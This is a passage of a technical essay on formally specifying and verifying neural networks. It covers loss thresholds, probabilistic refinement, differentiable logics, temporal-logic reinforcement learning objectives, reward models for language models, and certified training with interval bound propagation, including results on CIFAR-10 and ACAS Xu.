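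That requirement is weak, because the average can fall while the network loses a correct answer, as in the two-example model. Below a certain value this can no longer happen. A label with a probability above one half beats all the others, and the correct label's probability is above one half exactly when the loss is below ln 2, or about 0.693. Losses are never negative, so no single loss can exceed the sum of them all. With *N* examples, therefore,

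if the average loss is below ln 2 / *N*, every loss is below ln 2, and the network classifies every example correctly.

For 50,000 examples the threshold is about 0.000014. Keeping the average loss below that figure guarantees that no individual training example flips from right to wrong.

A classifier's average cross-entropy loss limits how many training examples it can get wrong. Each wrong answer adds at least ln 2 to the total loss, so an average of 0.01 over 50,000 examples allows at most 721 wrong answers. The average doesn't determine which examples are wrong, and a later checkpoint with the same average may get a different set wrong.

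The specification covers only the training sample, so a program that stores the labels also meets it. If some labels are wrong, the network must repeat them to meet the threshold. A language model can't get near its threshold without memorising the text, because several next words are often reasonable, and the model can't give each of them a probability close to 1.

Like the accuracies of the speech and topic models, the average losses of the parts can't be combined into an average loss for the whole system, because the first model changes which inputs the second one receives.

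### Refinement for programs that use chance

An average need not be a poor basis for refinement. Annabelle McIver and Carroll Morgan extended the refinement calculus to programs that make random choices, and their version compares averages throughout. In place of a condition *R* on the final state, they use a quantity *B*, which assigns a non-negative number to each final state, like the payout of a bet. For a program *P*, wp(*P*, *B*) is the average value of *B* that *P* is guaranteed to achieve from a given starting state. Then *P* ⊑ *Q* when

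for every quantity *B* and every starting state, wp(*P*, *B*) ≤ wp(*Q*, *B*).

If *B* is 1 where *R* holds and 0 elsewhere, wp(*P*, *B*) is the guaranteed probability that *P* finishes with *R* true, so this definition includes the older one as a special case.

In this calculus a developer can specify an error rate, which suits machine learning. For example, a program that is right 95 percent of the time on every input refines the specification "with probability 0.9 return the correct label, and otherwise return any label". For any *B*, the specification guarantees 0.9 times the value of the correct label plus 0.1 times the lowest value of any label. The program achieves 0.95 times the value of the correct label plus 0.05 times the average value of its wrong labels, which is at least as much.

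A falling loss establishes the inequality for only one quantity. We can view training as improving a program that draws a random example, runs the network on it and stops. If *B* is a score that rises as the loss falls, training raises the average of *B*, but the average of another quantity may fall.

Suppose a network that screens 1,000 patients makes 100 mistakes, of which 90 are false alarms and 10 are missed tumours. After an update it makes 80 mistakes, with 50 false alarms and 30 missed tumours. Accuracy has risen from 90 to 92 percent. But if a hospital gives each false alarm a weight of 1 and each missed tumour a weight of 20, the weighted total has risen from 290 to 650.

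Refined parts can be combined because the definition covers every quantity *B*. The network's answer goes into a larger program, such as the hospital's booking system, which may attach any value to it. If the new version is at least as good for every *B*, it is at least as good for the one the larger program uses. Training on a single score does not guarantee this, and training on every possible score would leave almost no room for change. For example, if a network always answers either "cat" or "dog" and chooses at random, the two probabilities add up to 1, so any update that changes them must lower one and cannot be a refinement.

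### Turning a formula into a loss

Instead of hoping that a loss on examples captures a requirement, a developer can write the requirement as a logical formula and compute a loss from it. A differentiable logic is a set of rules for doing so. The best known is DL2, which Marc Fischer and colleagues published in 2019. *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) sets out its main rules:

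| Formula | Loss |
|---|---|
| *x* ≤ *y* | max(*x* − *y*, 0) |
| *A* and *B* | loss of *A* + loss of *B* |
| *A* or *B* | loss of *A* × loss of *B* |
| if *A* then *B* | loss of "(not *A*) or *B*" |

DL2 has no rule for "not" in general. It moves the negation inwards until it reaches a comparison, and then reverses the comparison.

In the car-following example, with a closing speed of 10 metres per second and a braking rate of 5, the braking contract requires the braking *c* to be at least 5 if the gap *p* is more than 10 metres. The contract is translated as follows.

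1. Replace the implication: not (*p* > 10), or *c* ≥ 5.
2. Move the negation into the comparison: *p* ≤ 10, or 5 ≤ *c*.
3. Translate the comparisons: max(*p* − 10, 0) and max(5 − *c*, 0).
4. Multiply, because the connective is "or":

loss = max(*p* − 10, 0) × max(5 − *c*, 0)

This loss is zero exactly when the network satisfies the contract on that input, but other values are harder to interpret. If the gap is 60 metres and the network brakes at 4.9, the loss is 50 × 0.1 = 5, though the car is in no danger. If the gap is 10.1 metres and the network doesn't brake at all, the loss is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, a tenth as much, though the car has a hundredth of a second left to start braking.

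The familiar laws of logic also fail once the loss is above zero. "*A* and *A*" means the same as "*A*", but its loss is twice as large, so a developer who states a requirement twice doubles its weight relative to the rest of the objective. "*A* and (*B* or *C*)" means the same as "(*A* and *B*) or (*A* and *C*)", but if *A*, *B* and *C* each have a loss of 0.1, the first formula has a loss of 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11 and the second has a loss of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Refinement depends on replacing formulas with equivalent ones, and here each replacement can change what training does.

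Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, compared six such logics in the proof assistant Rocq, the new name of Coq, and corrected errors in earlier publications on the way. No logic had all the properties they wanted. The conflict is partly unavoidable. In Gödel logic, one of the older candidates, the value of "*A* and *B*" is the smaller of the two truth values, which keeps the laws intact. But training then gets a signal only from the worse clause and none from the other. In 2020 Varnai and Dimarogonas proved that no way of combining two numbers can meet all of these demands:

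- combining a number with itself returns that number;
- grouping doesn't matter;
- improving either number always improves the result.

Let *c* = *a* ∧ *b*, where ∧ is the combining operation. Then *a* ∧ *c* = (*a* ∧ *a*) ∧ *b* = *a* ∧ *b* = *c*. But *c* ∧ *c* is also *c*, so *a* and *c* give the same result when combined with *c*. If *a* and *c* differed, the better one would give a better result, so *a* = *c*. The same reasoning from the other side gives *b* = *c*. The operation can therefore combine only equal numbers.

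Something has to go, and Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, give up the first demand. Their logic, QLL, translates *x* ≤ *y* as *x* − *y*, without cutting it off at zero, so a negative value means that the network meets the requirement with room to spare. For a chosen number *p*, the connectives are

*a* and *b* = (1/*p*) ln(e^(*pa*) + e^(*pb*))

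*a* or *b* = −(1/*p*) ln(e^(−*pa*) + e^(−*pb*))

As *p* grows, these approach the larger and the smaller of the two numbers. Stating a requirement twice now adds (ln 2)/*p* to the value, which is 0.139 for *p* = 5, instead of doubling it.

On a single input, a value below zero by a small margin guarantees that the requirement holds. The value of "and" is never below the larger of its two parts, so if it is zero or less, both clauses hold. The value of "or" can be below zero when neither alternative holds. If each of two alternatives misses by 0.1, for example, the formula gives −0.039 for *p* = 5. At that *p*, a value of −0.139 or lower guarantees that at least one alternative holds.

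An update can improve the value of "and" while breaking a clause that the network already met. Suppose a network breaks one clause by 0.5 and meets another with 1 to spare, and after an update it breaks them by 0.3 and 0.2. The value has improved from 0.50 to 0.39, but the network no longer meets the second clause. Once the value is zero or less, both clauses hold for as long as it stays there, much as every training example stays correctly classified while the training loss is below ln 2 / *N*.

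### The inputs nobody tried

These guarantees cover one input at a time, while the contract is about all of them. Property-driven training, the usual name for this approach, therefore minimises

the average over examples of [ordinary loss + *λ* × the largest logical loss near the example]

where *λ* sets the weight of the requirement. Nobody can compute the largest loss over infinitely many nearby inputs exactly during training, so the computer estimates it by an attack. It starts near the example and repeatedly moves the input a little in the direction that raises the logical loss.

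Fischer and colleagues proved that a DL2 loss is zero if and only if the requirement holds. In *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026) consider this of little use because in practice the loss is never exactly zero. That is too harsh for a single input, since any braking rate of 5 or more gives exactly zero in the example above. But a loss of zero on every input the attack tried doesn't imply a loss of zero on the rest. DL2 also weakens the attack. Flinkow points out that its loss is flat wherever the network meets the requirement, so an attack that starts there has no direction to move in, even if a violation is close by.

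Capucci and colleagues prove a stronger theorem for QLL. They define a logic in which each proof has a number attached, and show that e^(−loss) equals the degree to which the requirement is provable, for every value of the loss. A lower loss therefore always means a higher degree of satisfaction. The theorem applies to one input at a time, because the logic can't yet express "for all inputs" over a continuous range. They also argue that yes-or-no verdicts are the wrong goal, because two almost identical networks can fall on opposite sides of a tolerance. This is a fair point about robustness, where someone picked the tolerance *δ* more or less arbitrarily, but it is less convincing for a contract meant to ensure that two cars never collide.

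Flinkow and colleagues tested the logics on small image classifiers. A requirement had to hold for every image whose pixels each differed from those of a test image by at most a fixed amount. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of test images for which an attack found no violation, then the percentage for which the verifier Marabou proved within 30 seconds that none existed. Both are averages over five random seeds. STL is the logic of Varnai and Dimarogonas.

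| Requirement | No logic | DL2 | STL | QLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits: the correct label's score exceeds a threshold | 19.3 / 2.0 | 100 / 24.2 | 100 / 93.4 | 100 / 93.4 |
| Handwritten digits: the correct label has the highest score | 0 / 0 | 70.4 / 10.4 | 68.5 / 0 | 67.7 / 46.0 |
| Fashion pictures: the correct label of a garment outscores all footwear, and vice versa | 35.8 / 19.0 | 99.8 / 31.0 | 99.8 / 25.8 | 99.0 / 87.2 |
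| Dice: of each pair of opposite faces, the network reports exactly one | 25.6 / 6.2 | 90.0 / 3.2 | 41.8 / 10.6 | 51.5 / 14.7 |

QLL has the highest share of proofs in every row, tied with STL in the top row. That row involves a single comparison and no "and" or "or", so the large gap there between DL2 and the other two logics must come from how they treat comparisons. Flinkow and colleagues suspect that the flat region in DL2's loss and the range of values the loss can take cause the gap.

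The attack results poorly predicted the verification results. On the second requirement, networks trained with Gödel logic survived the attack on 94.7 percent of images. Marabou could not prove the requirement for any of the images it checked, and it timed out on only 0.4 percent, so it found a violation near almost every one.

The 46.0 percent for QLL also has a standard deviation of 23.2 points across seeds, so a developer who trains once may get a much better or much worse network. On the dice, DL2 did worse than training without logic. Flinkow and colleagues describe the experiments as purely demonstrative, and they have no bound that connects the loss on test images to whether the exact requirement holds. Such a bound would be valuable because proving the requirement takes far more computation than training.

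The wording of the requirement makes a large difference. In slides from January 2026, Flinkow reported results for a weaker rule on the same kind of dice pictures, which only forbade the network from reporting two opposite faces together. An unfinished logic with the same design as QLL reached a 100 percent share of proofs under this rule, for the same size of pixel change. But a network that reports no faces also obeys the rule. Requiring exactly one face from each pair rules out this trivial solution. QLL's share of proofs under that stricter rule was 14.7 percent, though other differences between the two experiments may account for some of the drop.

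Adding a requirement also reduces accuracy on the original task. The same slides describe a controller for a gliding drone that should pitch up when the drone is just above its intended path, moving fast and pitching down quickly. The controller trained on data alone never did this in the tests. Training with DL2 made it do so on every test input, and an attack found no violation near 95 percent of those inputs. However, its typical error in following the training data rose from 0.0004 to 0.0012.

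Each of these networks has a proof only if Marabou finds one, whatever loss it was trained with. *Continuous Verification of Machine Learning* (Komendantskaya, Kokke and Kienitz, 2020) builds a method on this separation of training from verification. A programmer usually has to verify one particular program, but someone who trains networks can discard any that fail and train others with the failures in mind until one passes. The logical loss affects how often this succeeds, but only the verifier provides a guarantee. Cordeiro and colleagues accordingly call the translation of formulas into losses the weakest form of property-based training. Stronger forms, such as training against a proved bound on the worst case, can express fewer kinds of requirement.

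### Requirements about behaviour over time

A logical formula can also serve as the objective, without being translated into a loss on examples. Reinforcement learning researchers often use linear temporal logic (LTL), whose formulas describe sequences of events with words such as "always" and "eventually". For example, "always eventually at the dock" means that a robot keeps returning to its dock forever. The objective is to find the policy most likely to satisfy the formula.

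This is an excellent specification because the formula has an exact meaning for every possible run and follows the ordinary laws of logic. Guarantees for separate formulas also combine. For example, a policy that satisfies each of two formulas with a probability of at least 0.95 satisfies both with a probability of at least 0.90. But such a policy is difficult to learn from trials.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that a learner can offer a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee for an LTL formula in every environment if and only if the formula is finitary. A PAC guarantee means that, with high probability, the learner finds a policy close to the best one within a number of trials that a developer can bound in advance. A formula is finitary if an observer can always tell after a fixed number of steps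 whether a run satisfies it. For example, "reach the door within 100 steps" is finitary, but "eventually reach the door" is not.

A machine with two buttons shows why. One button does nothing, and the other opens a door with some small probability *q* at each press. If the objective is "eventually open the door", pressing the working button forever succeeds with probability 1, and pressing the dead one never succeeds. If *q* is one in a million, a learner that presses each button a million times still has a 37 percent chance of never seeing the door open, and then it has to guess which button works. More presses would help, but the learner doesn't know *q*, and for any number of presses it chooses in advance, some smaller *q* makes it very unlikely to see the door open. With the finitary objective "open the door within 100 presses", a wrong guess hardly matters for this *q*, because even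 the working button succeeds only about once in 10,000 attempts.

Alur and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, also prove that some LTL formulas have no PAC algorithm. A common practice is to convert a formula into rewards, usually discounted so that a reward received *t* steps in the future counts *γ*ᵗ times its value for some *γ* just below 1. The paper proves that no such conversion works robustly for LTL in general, because a tiny change in the environment can change which policies satisfy the formula.

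Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for each visit to the dock. One route takes it there at every step, but with a 1 in 1,000 chance each time that it wrecks itself. A slower route takes it there every second step and is safe. With *γ* = 0.99, the total discounted reward is about 91 for the risky route and 50 for the safe one. Training would choose the risky route, on which the robot is certain to wreck itself eventually, so the probability of satisfying the formula is zero. The safe route earns more only if *γ* is above 0.999. In general, *γ* must be above 1 − *q*, where *q* is the chance of a wreck at each step, and the developer doesn't know *q*.

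Researchers have proposed more careful conversions, but *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) finds the same pattern in a series of them. Each has adjustable settings, and the best policy for the rewards is proven to be the best for the formula only in a limit that the settings can never reach. The earliest, from 2014, also turned out to have counterexamples.

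Despite these theorems, a learner can provide PAC guarantees if it is given some information about the environment, such as the smallest transition probability. In the button example, it could then calculate how many presses are enough. Alur and colleagues note that existing algorithms often work well in practice, and they left open whether any algorithm could at least converge to the best policy without such information. Le and colleagues found one in 2024, and *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) gives a more direct one that works in stages with increasingly accurate estimates. For a narrower class of objectives, *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) bounds the number of samples needed when the learner can query a simulator. It leaves the broader class that contains LTL to future work.

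Convergence in the limit is a weaker guarantee than a loop variant. The variant in the square-root program starts at *n* + 1 and falls at every pass, so the developer has an upper bound on the number of passes. The theorem gives no such bound for a learner that converges in the limit, so a developer who stops the learner at a given time cannot tell from the theorem whether it has converged.

### Rewards for language models

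The companies that build chatbots usually begin with a written document about how the model should behave. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec. The text is in ordinary language, so developers need several steps to get from it to a number that training can raise. In a common arrangement, graders, who may be people or other language models, read two replies to the same prompt and choose the one that fits the document better. A separate network, the reward model, then learns to assign a number *r* to each reply so that

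probability that a grader prefers *A* to *B* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

If graders prefer reply *A* to reply *B* three times out of four, the reward for *A* should be higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. Reinforcement learning then changes the language model so that its replies get a higher average reward, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the original model. Alternatively, a grader scores each reply directly against a list of criteria.

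Training replaces the document with graders' choices, then with a reward model, then with the average reward, and a refinement proof would need each version to imply the one before it. The graders' choices don't imply obedience to the document, because a grader can overlook a false claim or misread a rule. The reward model matches those choices on a sample of replies, and may give high scores to unusual replies that no grader has seen. A high average reward guarantees even less, since a few very bad replies barely affect it.

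Suppose the document forbids the model from revealing a user's password. A cautious model never reveals one, but it sometimes refuses harmless requests, so its average reward is 0.8. A more helpful model earns 1 for every reply except one in 1,000, which reveals a password and earns −10. Its average is 0.989, so training favors it. The penalty would have to exceed 199 for the cautious model to score higher, or about 200,000 if the leak happened once in a million replies. For any fixed penalty, a model that leaks rarely enough still scores higher than the cautious one, so the penalty can't express "never", just as a fixed *γ* can't express "forever".

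For some tasks a program can replace the graders. A model that writes mathematical proofs can get a reward of 1 whenever a proof assistant such as Lean accepts its proof. The proof assistant checks every inference, so if its own code is sound, an accepted proof is a correct proof of the stated theorem. Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the question. If the model also writes the formal statement, it can earn the reward by proving something easier.

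This kind of reward verifies the model's outputs but not the model. If a proof assistant checks each output and passes only accepted proofs to the user, the combined system meets an exact contract, which is to return a correct proof or nothing. It would meet this contract even if the model's weights were random. Training changes how often the user gets an answer, which matters a great deal to the user, but it adds nothing to the guarantee. The verified compiler CompCert has a contract of the same form, because it may refuse to translate a program but never translates one wrongly.

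Tests are a weaker check. If a square-root program were tested only on 10, 50 and 1,000, a model would earn the full reward for writing either the flawed version beginning with *q* := *n* or a program that lists the three answers. The correct program would earn the same reward, so training on these rewards would not favor it over the other two.

In November 2025 Karpathy returned to his idea of Software 2.0 and argued that verifiability best predicts which tasks suit it. If a task is verifiable, he wrote, a network "can be trained to work extremely well" (quoted in Willison 2025). He said the training environment must let the network start a new attempt, make many attempts efficiently, and receive an automatic reward for each one.

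Karpathy calls a task verifiable if a program can score any given attempt, whereas a verifier such as Marabou determines whether a property holds for all inputs in a region. His claim is about how good a network can become, and it does not imply that the network will be right on the next input. But a verifiable task often allows a useful safeguard, because the check that supplies the reward during training can also run when people use the network.

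The integer square root is verifiable in this way, because anyone can check whether an answer *r* satisfies *r*² ≤ *n* < (*r* + 1)². The straight-line model answers 2 for *n* = 3, which fails the check because 4 is greater than 3. The program can then fall back on the slower method known to be correct, so it never returns a wrong root. Someone had to write this check, as the postcondition of the original specification, and nobody has an equivalent for a photo caption.

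## Training against a proved bound

An attack tries only some of the inputs near an example, so it can miss the one with the highest loss. Certified training instead computes a proved upper bound on the loss over all inputs in a region around the example, and gradient updates lower that bound.

### Pushing a box through a network

The cheapest such calculation is interval bound propagation, or IBP. Each input gets an interval instead of a single value, so a list of inputs becomes a box. The computer then works out an interval for every unit, one layer at a time. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, set out the rules. If a layer multiplies its inputs by the weights *W* and adds *b*, and the input intervals have centres *c* and radii *r*, then

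new centre = *W* × *c* + *b*

new radius = |*W*| × *r*

where |*W*| is *W* without its minus signs. The step that replaces negative numbers with zero, which researchers call ReLU, applies to both ends of each interval.

*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) illustrates this with the network *y* = 2 − ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂), where both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The sum lies between −2 and 2, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 2, and so does *y*. This short calculation proves that *y* is never negative for all of the infinitely many inputs in this range.

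A classifier's margin is the score of the correct label minus the score of a wrong one. The classifier is right if its margin is positive for every wrong label. Suppose a classifier has two inputs and two labels, and its margin is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ with weights 1 and 2. On the example (1, 0.2) the margin is 1.4, so the classifier is right. If each input can vary by up to 0.5 in either direction, the interval for the margin has centre 1.4 and radius 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.5, so it runs from −0.1 to 2.9. Within this interval, the cross-entropy loss is highest at a margin of −0.1, where it is ln(1 + e^0.1), or about 0.744.

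Training lowers this bound like any other loss. The bound's gradient is −0.262 for *w*₁ and 0.157 for *w*₂, so one step with a learning rate of 1 changes the weights to 1.262 and 1.843. The lowest margin rises to 0.078 and the bound falls to 0.655. Because the lowest margin is now positive, the calculation proves that the classifier is right on every input in the box.

Ordinary training on this example would have raised both weights, because both inputs are positive. Training against the bound lowered *w*₂, because *x*₂ can fall to −0.3 inside the box, and a larger *w*₂ then increases the loss. The second input may still help classify unaltered examples, but the network now relies on it less. This is one reason certified training reduces accuracy on unaltered examples.

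If the bound for an example is below ln 2 (about 0.693), every margin in its box is positive, so the network's answer is correct on every input in the box. This is the same threshold that guarantees a correct answer on a single input.

### Where the bound is loose

The bound was exact in the two-input classifier, but in deeper networks it usually isn't. For example, a network that computes ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x*) for *x* between 0 and 1 always outputs 0. The interval calculation gives each unit the range 0 to 1, so it bounds their difference between 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1. It treats the units as if they varied independently, although their values are always equal.

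The result is correct, since 0 lies between −1 and 1, but it is too loose to prove even that the output stays below 0.5. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) gives an example of the same problem in a classifier. The wrong label's score minus the right label's score is never above −0.3, so the classifier is robust, but the interval bound on this difference is 0.6, which does not prove robustness.

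Cutting the input region into pieces tightens the bounds. If we split the range from 0 to 1 into ten equal parts and analyse each separately, the bounds on ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x*) shrink to ±0.1. But a photograph has thousands of inputs, and halving the range of each one would produce more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ pieces.

Mao and colleagues cite findings that the error grows exponentially with the number of layers. Training against the bound counteracts this, because an update can lower the bound by making the network easier to analyse as well as by improving its answers. Networks trained this way have more units that output zero, and a unit that outputs zero throughout the box adds no width to later intervals.

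Training with tighter bounds usually produces worse networks, contrary to what one would expect. Mao and colleagues report that researchers blame the loss, which is less smooth under tighter bounds and can jump when the weights change slightly. Gradient descent lowers the loosest bound most easily.

### Giving up the bound during training

Because pure interval training costs so much accuracy, recent methods mix the interval loss with the loss from an attack. One of the best known, MTL-IBP, minimises

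(1 − *α*) × (loss on an attacked input) + *α* × (interval loss)

The attack loss is at most the true worst loss in the box, and the interval loss is at least the true worst loss, so a mixture of the two can be above or below it. Suppose the attack finds a loss of 0.1, the true worst loss is 0.8 and the interval loss is 5. With a weight of *α* = 0.01 on the interval loss, the mixture is 0.149, which is below ln 2 even though some input in the box gets the wrong label.

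A related method, SABR, computes intervals only for a small box around the attacked input, leaving out most of the original box. TAPS uses intervals for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest. All three methods train without a sound bound, unlike plain IBP and CROWN-IBP, a refinement of IBP that tightens the bound on the final output.

The mixed methods therefore need a separate proof after training. The verifier splits the problem into cases, such as whether a given unit is above or below zero, and computes a bound for each. It keeps splitting until it has proved every case, found a counterexample or run out of time. Because the worst-case running time grows exponentially with network size, training still includes some interval loss. A network trained on attacks alone may be just as robust, but the verifier rarely finishes in time.

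### Results on small photographs

Researchers usually compare these methods on CIFAR-10, where pixel values run from 0 to 255. The easier test allows each value to change by at most 2, and the harder one by at most 8. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no permitted change alters the predicted label.

Mao and colleagues reimplemented the main methods in one library, CTBench, fixed errors in earlier code and tuned each method's settings. Much of the claimed advantage of newer methods disappeared when the older ones were implemented and tuned with the same care. The same network design reaches 91.27 percent ordinary accuracy with standard training.

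Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) point out in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that every method has settings that trade ordinary accuracy against certified accuracy, but most publications report only one choice. CTBench favoured certified accuracy, and its MTL-IBP network beat its SABR network on both measures at the smaller perturbation. Kaulen and colleagues used automatic search to try 300 configurations of each method and kept every one that no other configuration beat on both measures. They found that SABR can have higher ordinary accuracy than MTL-IBP with nearly the same certified accuracy, so neither method is better overall. CROWN-IBP improved most, from 67.60 percent ordinary and 57.11 percent certified accuracy in CTBench to 76.33 and 60.94 percent.

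In two recent methods, a student network learns to imitate a teacher network trained on attacks, while an interval loss keeps the student verifiable. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) introduces CC-Dist, in which the student imitates the teacher's internal features. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduces AD-CERT, in which the student imitates the teacher's output probabilities. Both methods again prove the property after training.

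The table gives ordinary and certified accuracy in percent. "Retuned" marks configurations from the search by Kaulen and colleagues. The first three rows come from CTBench, and the CC-Dist and AD-CERT figures come from the developers of those methods.

| Training method | Ordinary, change of 2 | Certified, change of 2 | Ordinary, change of 8 | Certified, change of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks only | 88.67 | about 0 | 78.71 | about 0 |
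| IBP | 67.49 | 55.99 | 48.51 | 35.28 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 64.41 | 54.28 | 35.41 |
| IBP, retuned | 71.40 | 55.54 | 52.59 | 35.09 |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | 79.87 | 64.54 | 54.18 | 35.27 |
| SABR, retuned | 81.96 | 64.11 | 56.06 | 34.26 |
| CC-Dist | 81.55 | 64.60 | 55.13 | 35.52 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 | 65.08 | 53.69 | 35.84 |

The zeros in the first row are extrapolated from ten images. Mao and colleagues gave the verifier 1,000 seconds for each of the first ten, and it proved none of them robust. The network trained on attacks at the smaller perturbation still withstood a strong attack on 72.41 percent of the test images, but it lacks a proof of robustness.

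At the smaller perturbation, the best methods have improved on plain IBP by about nine points of certified accuracy and more than ten points of ordinary accuracy. At the larger one, every row with a proof has a certified accuracy between 34 and 36 percent, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress there has stalled. SortNet reaches 40.39 percent certified and 54.84 percent ordinary accuracy at the larger perturbation, but it uses an architecture that limits how fast any output can change with the input, and its certified accuracy at the smaller perturbation is only 56.94 percent.

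Small differences in the table deserve little weight. When Melis and colleagues retrained AD-CERT with the same settings at the larger perturbation, they got 35.60 percent instead of 35.84, and its lead over MTL-IBP in CTBench is 0.43 points. They also report that AD-CERT beats CC-Dist by 5.40 points of certified accuracy in a controlled comparison at the smaller perturbation. But that comparison used settings chosen for AD-CERT, and CC-Dist scored only 59.80 percent in it, compared with 64.60 in De Palma's own experiments. AD-CERT's lead over the higher figure is about half a point, and CC-Dist has the higher ordinary accuracy. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might narrow the gap.

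All these figures are probably somewhat high for new images, because researchers commonly use the test set to choose settings. Kaulen and colleagues did the same to keep their results comparable. When they chose settings on separate images instead, the results at the smaller perturbation were strictly worse for every method.

A certified accuracy of 65 percent means that 65 out of 100 test images have a proof. For a new photograph, a verifier can still prove that small changes won't alter the label, but it cannot prove that the label is right. Even this limited verification took Kaulen and colleagues 1,311 hours for the selected MTL-IBP networks at the smaller perturbation. Cutting the time limit per image from 1,000 seconds to 100 reduced the total to 208 hours without changing which configurations came out best.

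### What intervals cannot prove

Suitable networks exist in principle. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) proved that for any continuous function on a bounded region and any tolerance, some ReLU network approximates the function to within that tolerance, and the intervals computed for the network are within the same tolerance of the function's true ranges. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extended this to most other activation functions.

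They also proved that no procedure can construct such networks efficiently in general. Such a procedure could also be used to estimate the range of any network's outputs efficiently, and that problem is harder than the NP-complete problems, assuming a standard conjecture about complexity. The result applies even if developers already have a robust network and only want an equivalent one they can analyse with intervals. No series of routine steps, like those of refinement, can efficiently convert the one into the other for every network.

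Intervals cannot prove some specifications for any ReLU network. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, proved that for any ReLU network that classifies a certain set of three points on a line, intervals fail to prove some valid robustness requirement. This doesn't contradict the existence theorem, which allows a small error. The regions around the three points may touch, and where two regions with different labels meet, a continuous output has to pass through zero. Near that point, even a tiny error leaves the output's sign undecided.

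A second theorem covers regions with gaps between them, but only for networks with one hidden layer. The points lie two units apart with alternating labels, and the network must give the right label within a distance *α* of each point. If there are at least ⌈2/*α*⌉ + 5 points, interval arithmetic cannot prove the requirement for any such network. With *α* = 0.5, nine points are enough. A network with one hidden layer that meets the requirement always exists, so the obstacle is the method of proof.

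Tighter calculations reduce these limits but do not remove them. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, studied methods that bound each unit by straight lines instead of a box. With these methods, more functions of one variable have a network that can be analysed exactly. But for some simple convex functions of several variables, even the tightest method that treats units one at a time cannot exactly analyse any ReLU network that computes the function.

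These theorems concern a single pass over a whole region. A verifier that splits the region or the cases can often prove what one pass cannot, as splitting into ten pieces suggests in the ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x*) example.

### Properties over whole regions

Robustness requirements apply to a small box around each example. The ACAS Xu properties cover large regions of possible encounters, most of which contain no example. *ART* (abstraction refinement-guided training; Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) trains networks against requirements of this kind and divides the region into smaller pieces as training proceeds.

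Their illustration is a car's warning system. A radar measures the speed *v* at which an object approaches and its direction *θ*, and the network gives one score to "report" and one to "ignore". The requirement is that

for every *v* from 0 to 5 and every *θ* from 0.5 to 2.5, the score for "report" is higher than the score for "ignore"

so that the car never ignores an object ahead of it that is stationary or approaching. The network computes *p* = ReLU(*v* + 0.5*θ*) and *q* = ReLU(*v* − *θ*), scores "report" as *p* − *q* and scores "ignore" as 0.5*p* + *q*. At *v* = 4 and *θ* = 1 the scores are 1.5 and 5.25, so the untrained network breaks the requirement.

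For the whole region, intervals put "report" between −4.25 and 6.25 and "ignore" between 0.125 and 7.625. "Report" could therefore fall short by as much as 7.625 + 4.25 = 11.875. The true worst shortfall is 6.375, at *v* = 5 and *θ* = 0.5. Halving both ranges gives four smaller regions:

| Speed *v* | Direction *θ* | Worst shortfall, by intervals | True worst shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 5.375 | 2.625 |
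| 0 to 2.5 | 1.5 to 2.5 | 3.125 | 0.375 |
| 2.5 to 5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 9.125 | 6.375 |
| 2.5 to 5 | 1.5 to 2.5 | 6.875 | 4.125 |

The largest figure has dropped from 11.875 to 9.125, so the cut has halved the overestimate without changing the network.

The correctness loss is the distance from the worst output in the intervals to the nearest acceptable output, which here is the shortfall divided by √2. If it is zero in every region, then every possible output is acceptable and the network has the property. Each round of training has three parts:

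1. Compute the correctness loss for every region and the ordinary loss on the examples, and stop if the first is zero and the second is low enough.
2. Update the weights to lower the sum of the two losses.
3. Cut the regions with the largest correctness loss in half.

In the example, the correctness loss reached zero after 11 rounds, with the region cut into 76 pieces.

Unlike a zero logical loss at sampled points, ART's zero covers the whole region, provided the computer's arithmetic is accurate enough.

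### The ACAS Xu experiments

Of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, 36 broke at least one of the properties that applied to them. Lin and colleagues retrained these 36, and the 9 that were already safe, to see how much accuracy networks lose when trained to be provably safe. They bounded the networks' outputs more tightly than interval arithmetic does, and split the input region into up to 5,000 pieces before they started updating weights. The original training data was not public, so they sampled 10,000 situations for training and 5,000 for testing, and used the original networks' advice as the correct answers.

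All 45 retrained networks provably satisfied their properties. Without cutting regions, the method succeeded on 34 of the 36 unsafe networks and 8 of the 9 safe ones. Cutting regions raised the average training time per network from about 58 to 69 seconds.

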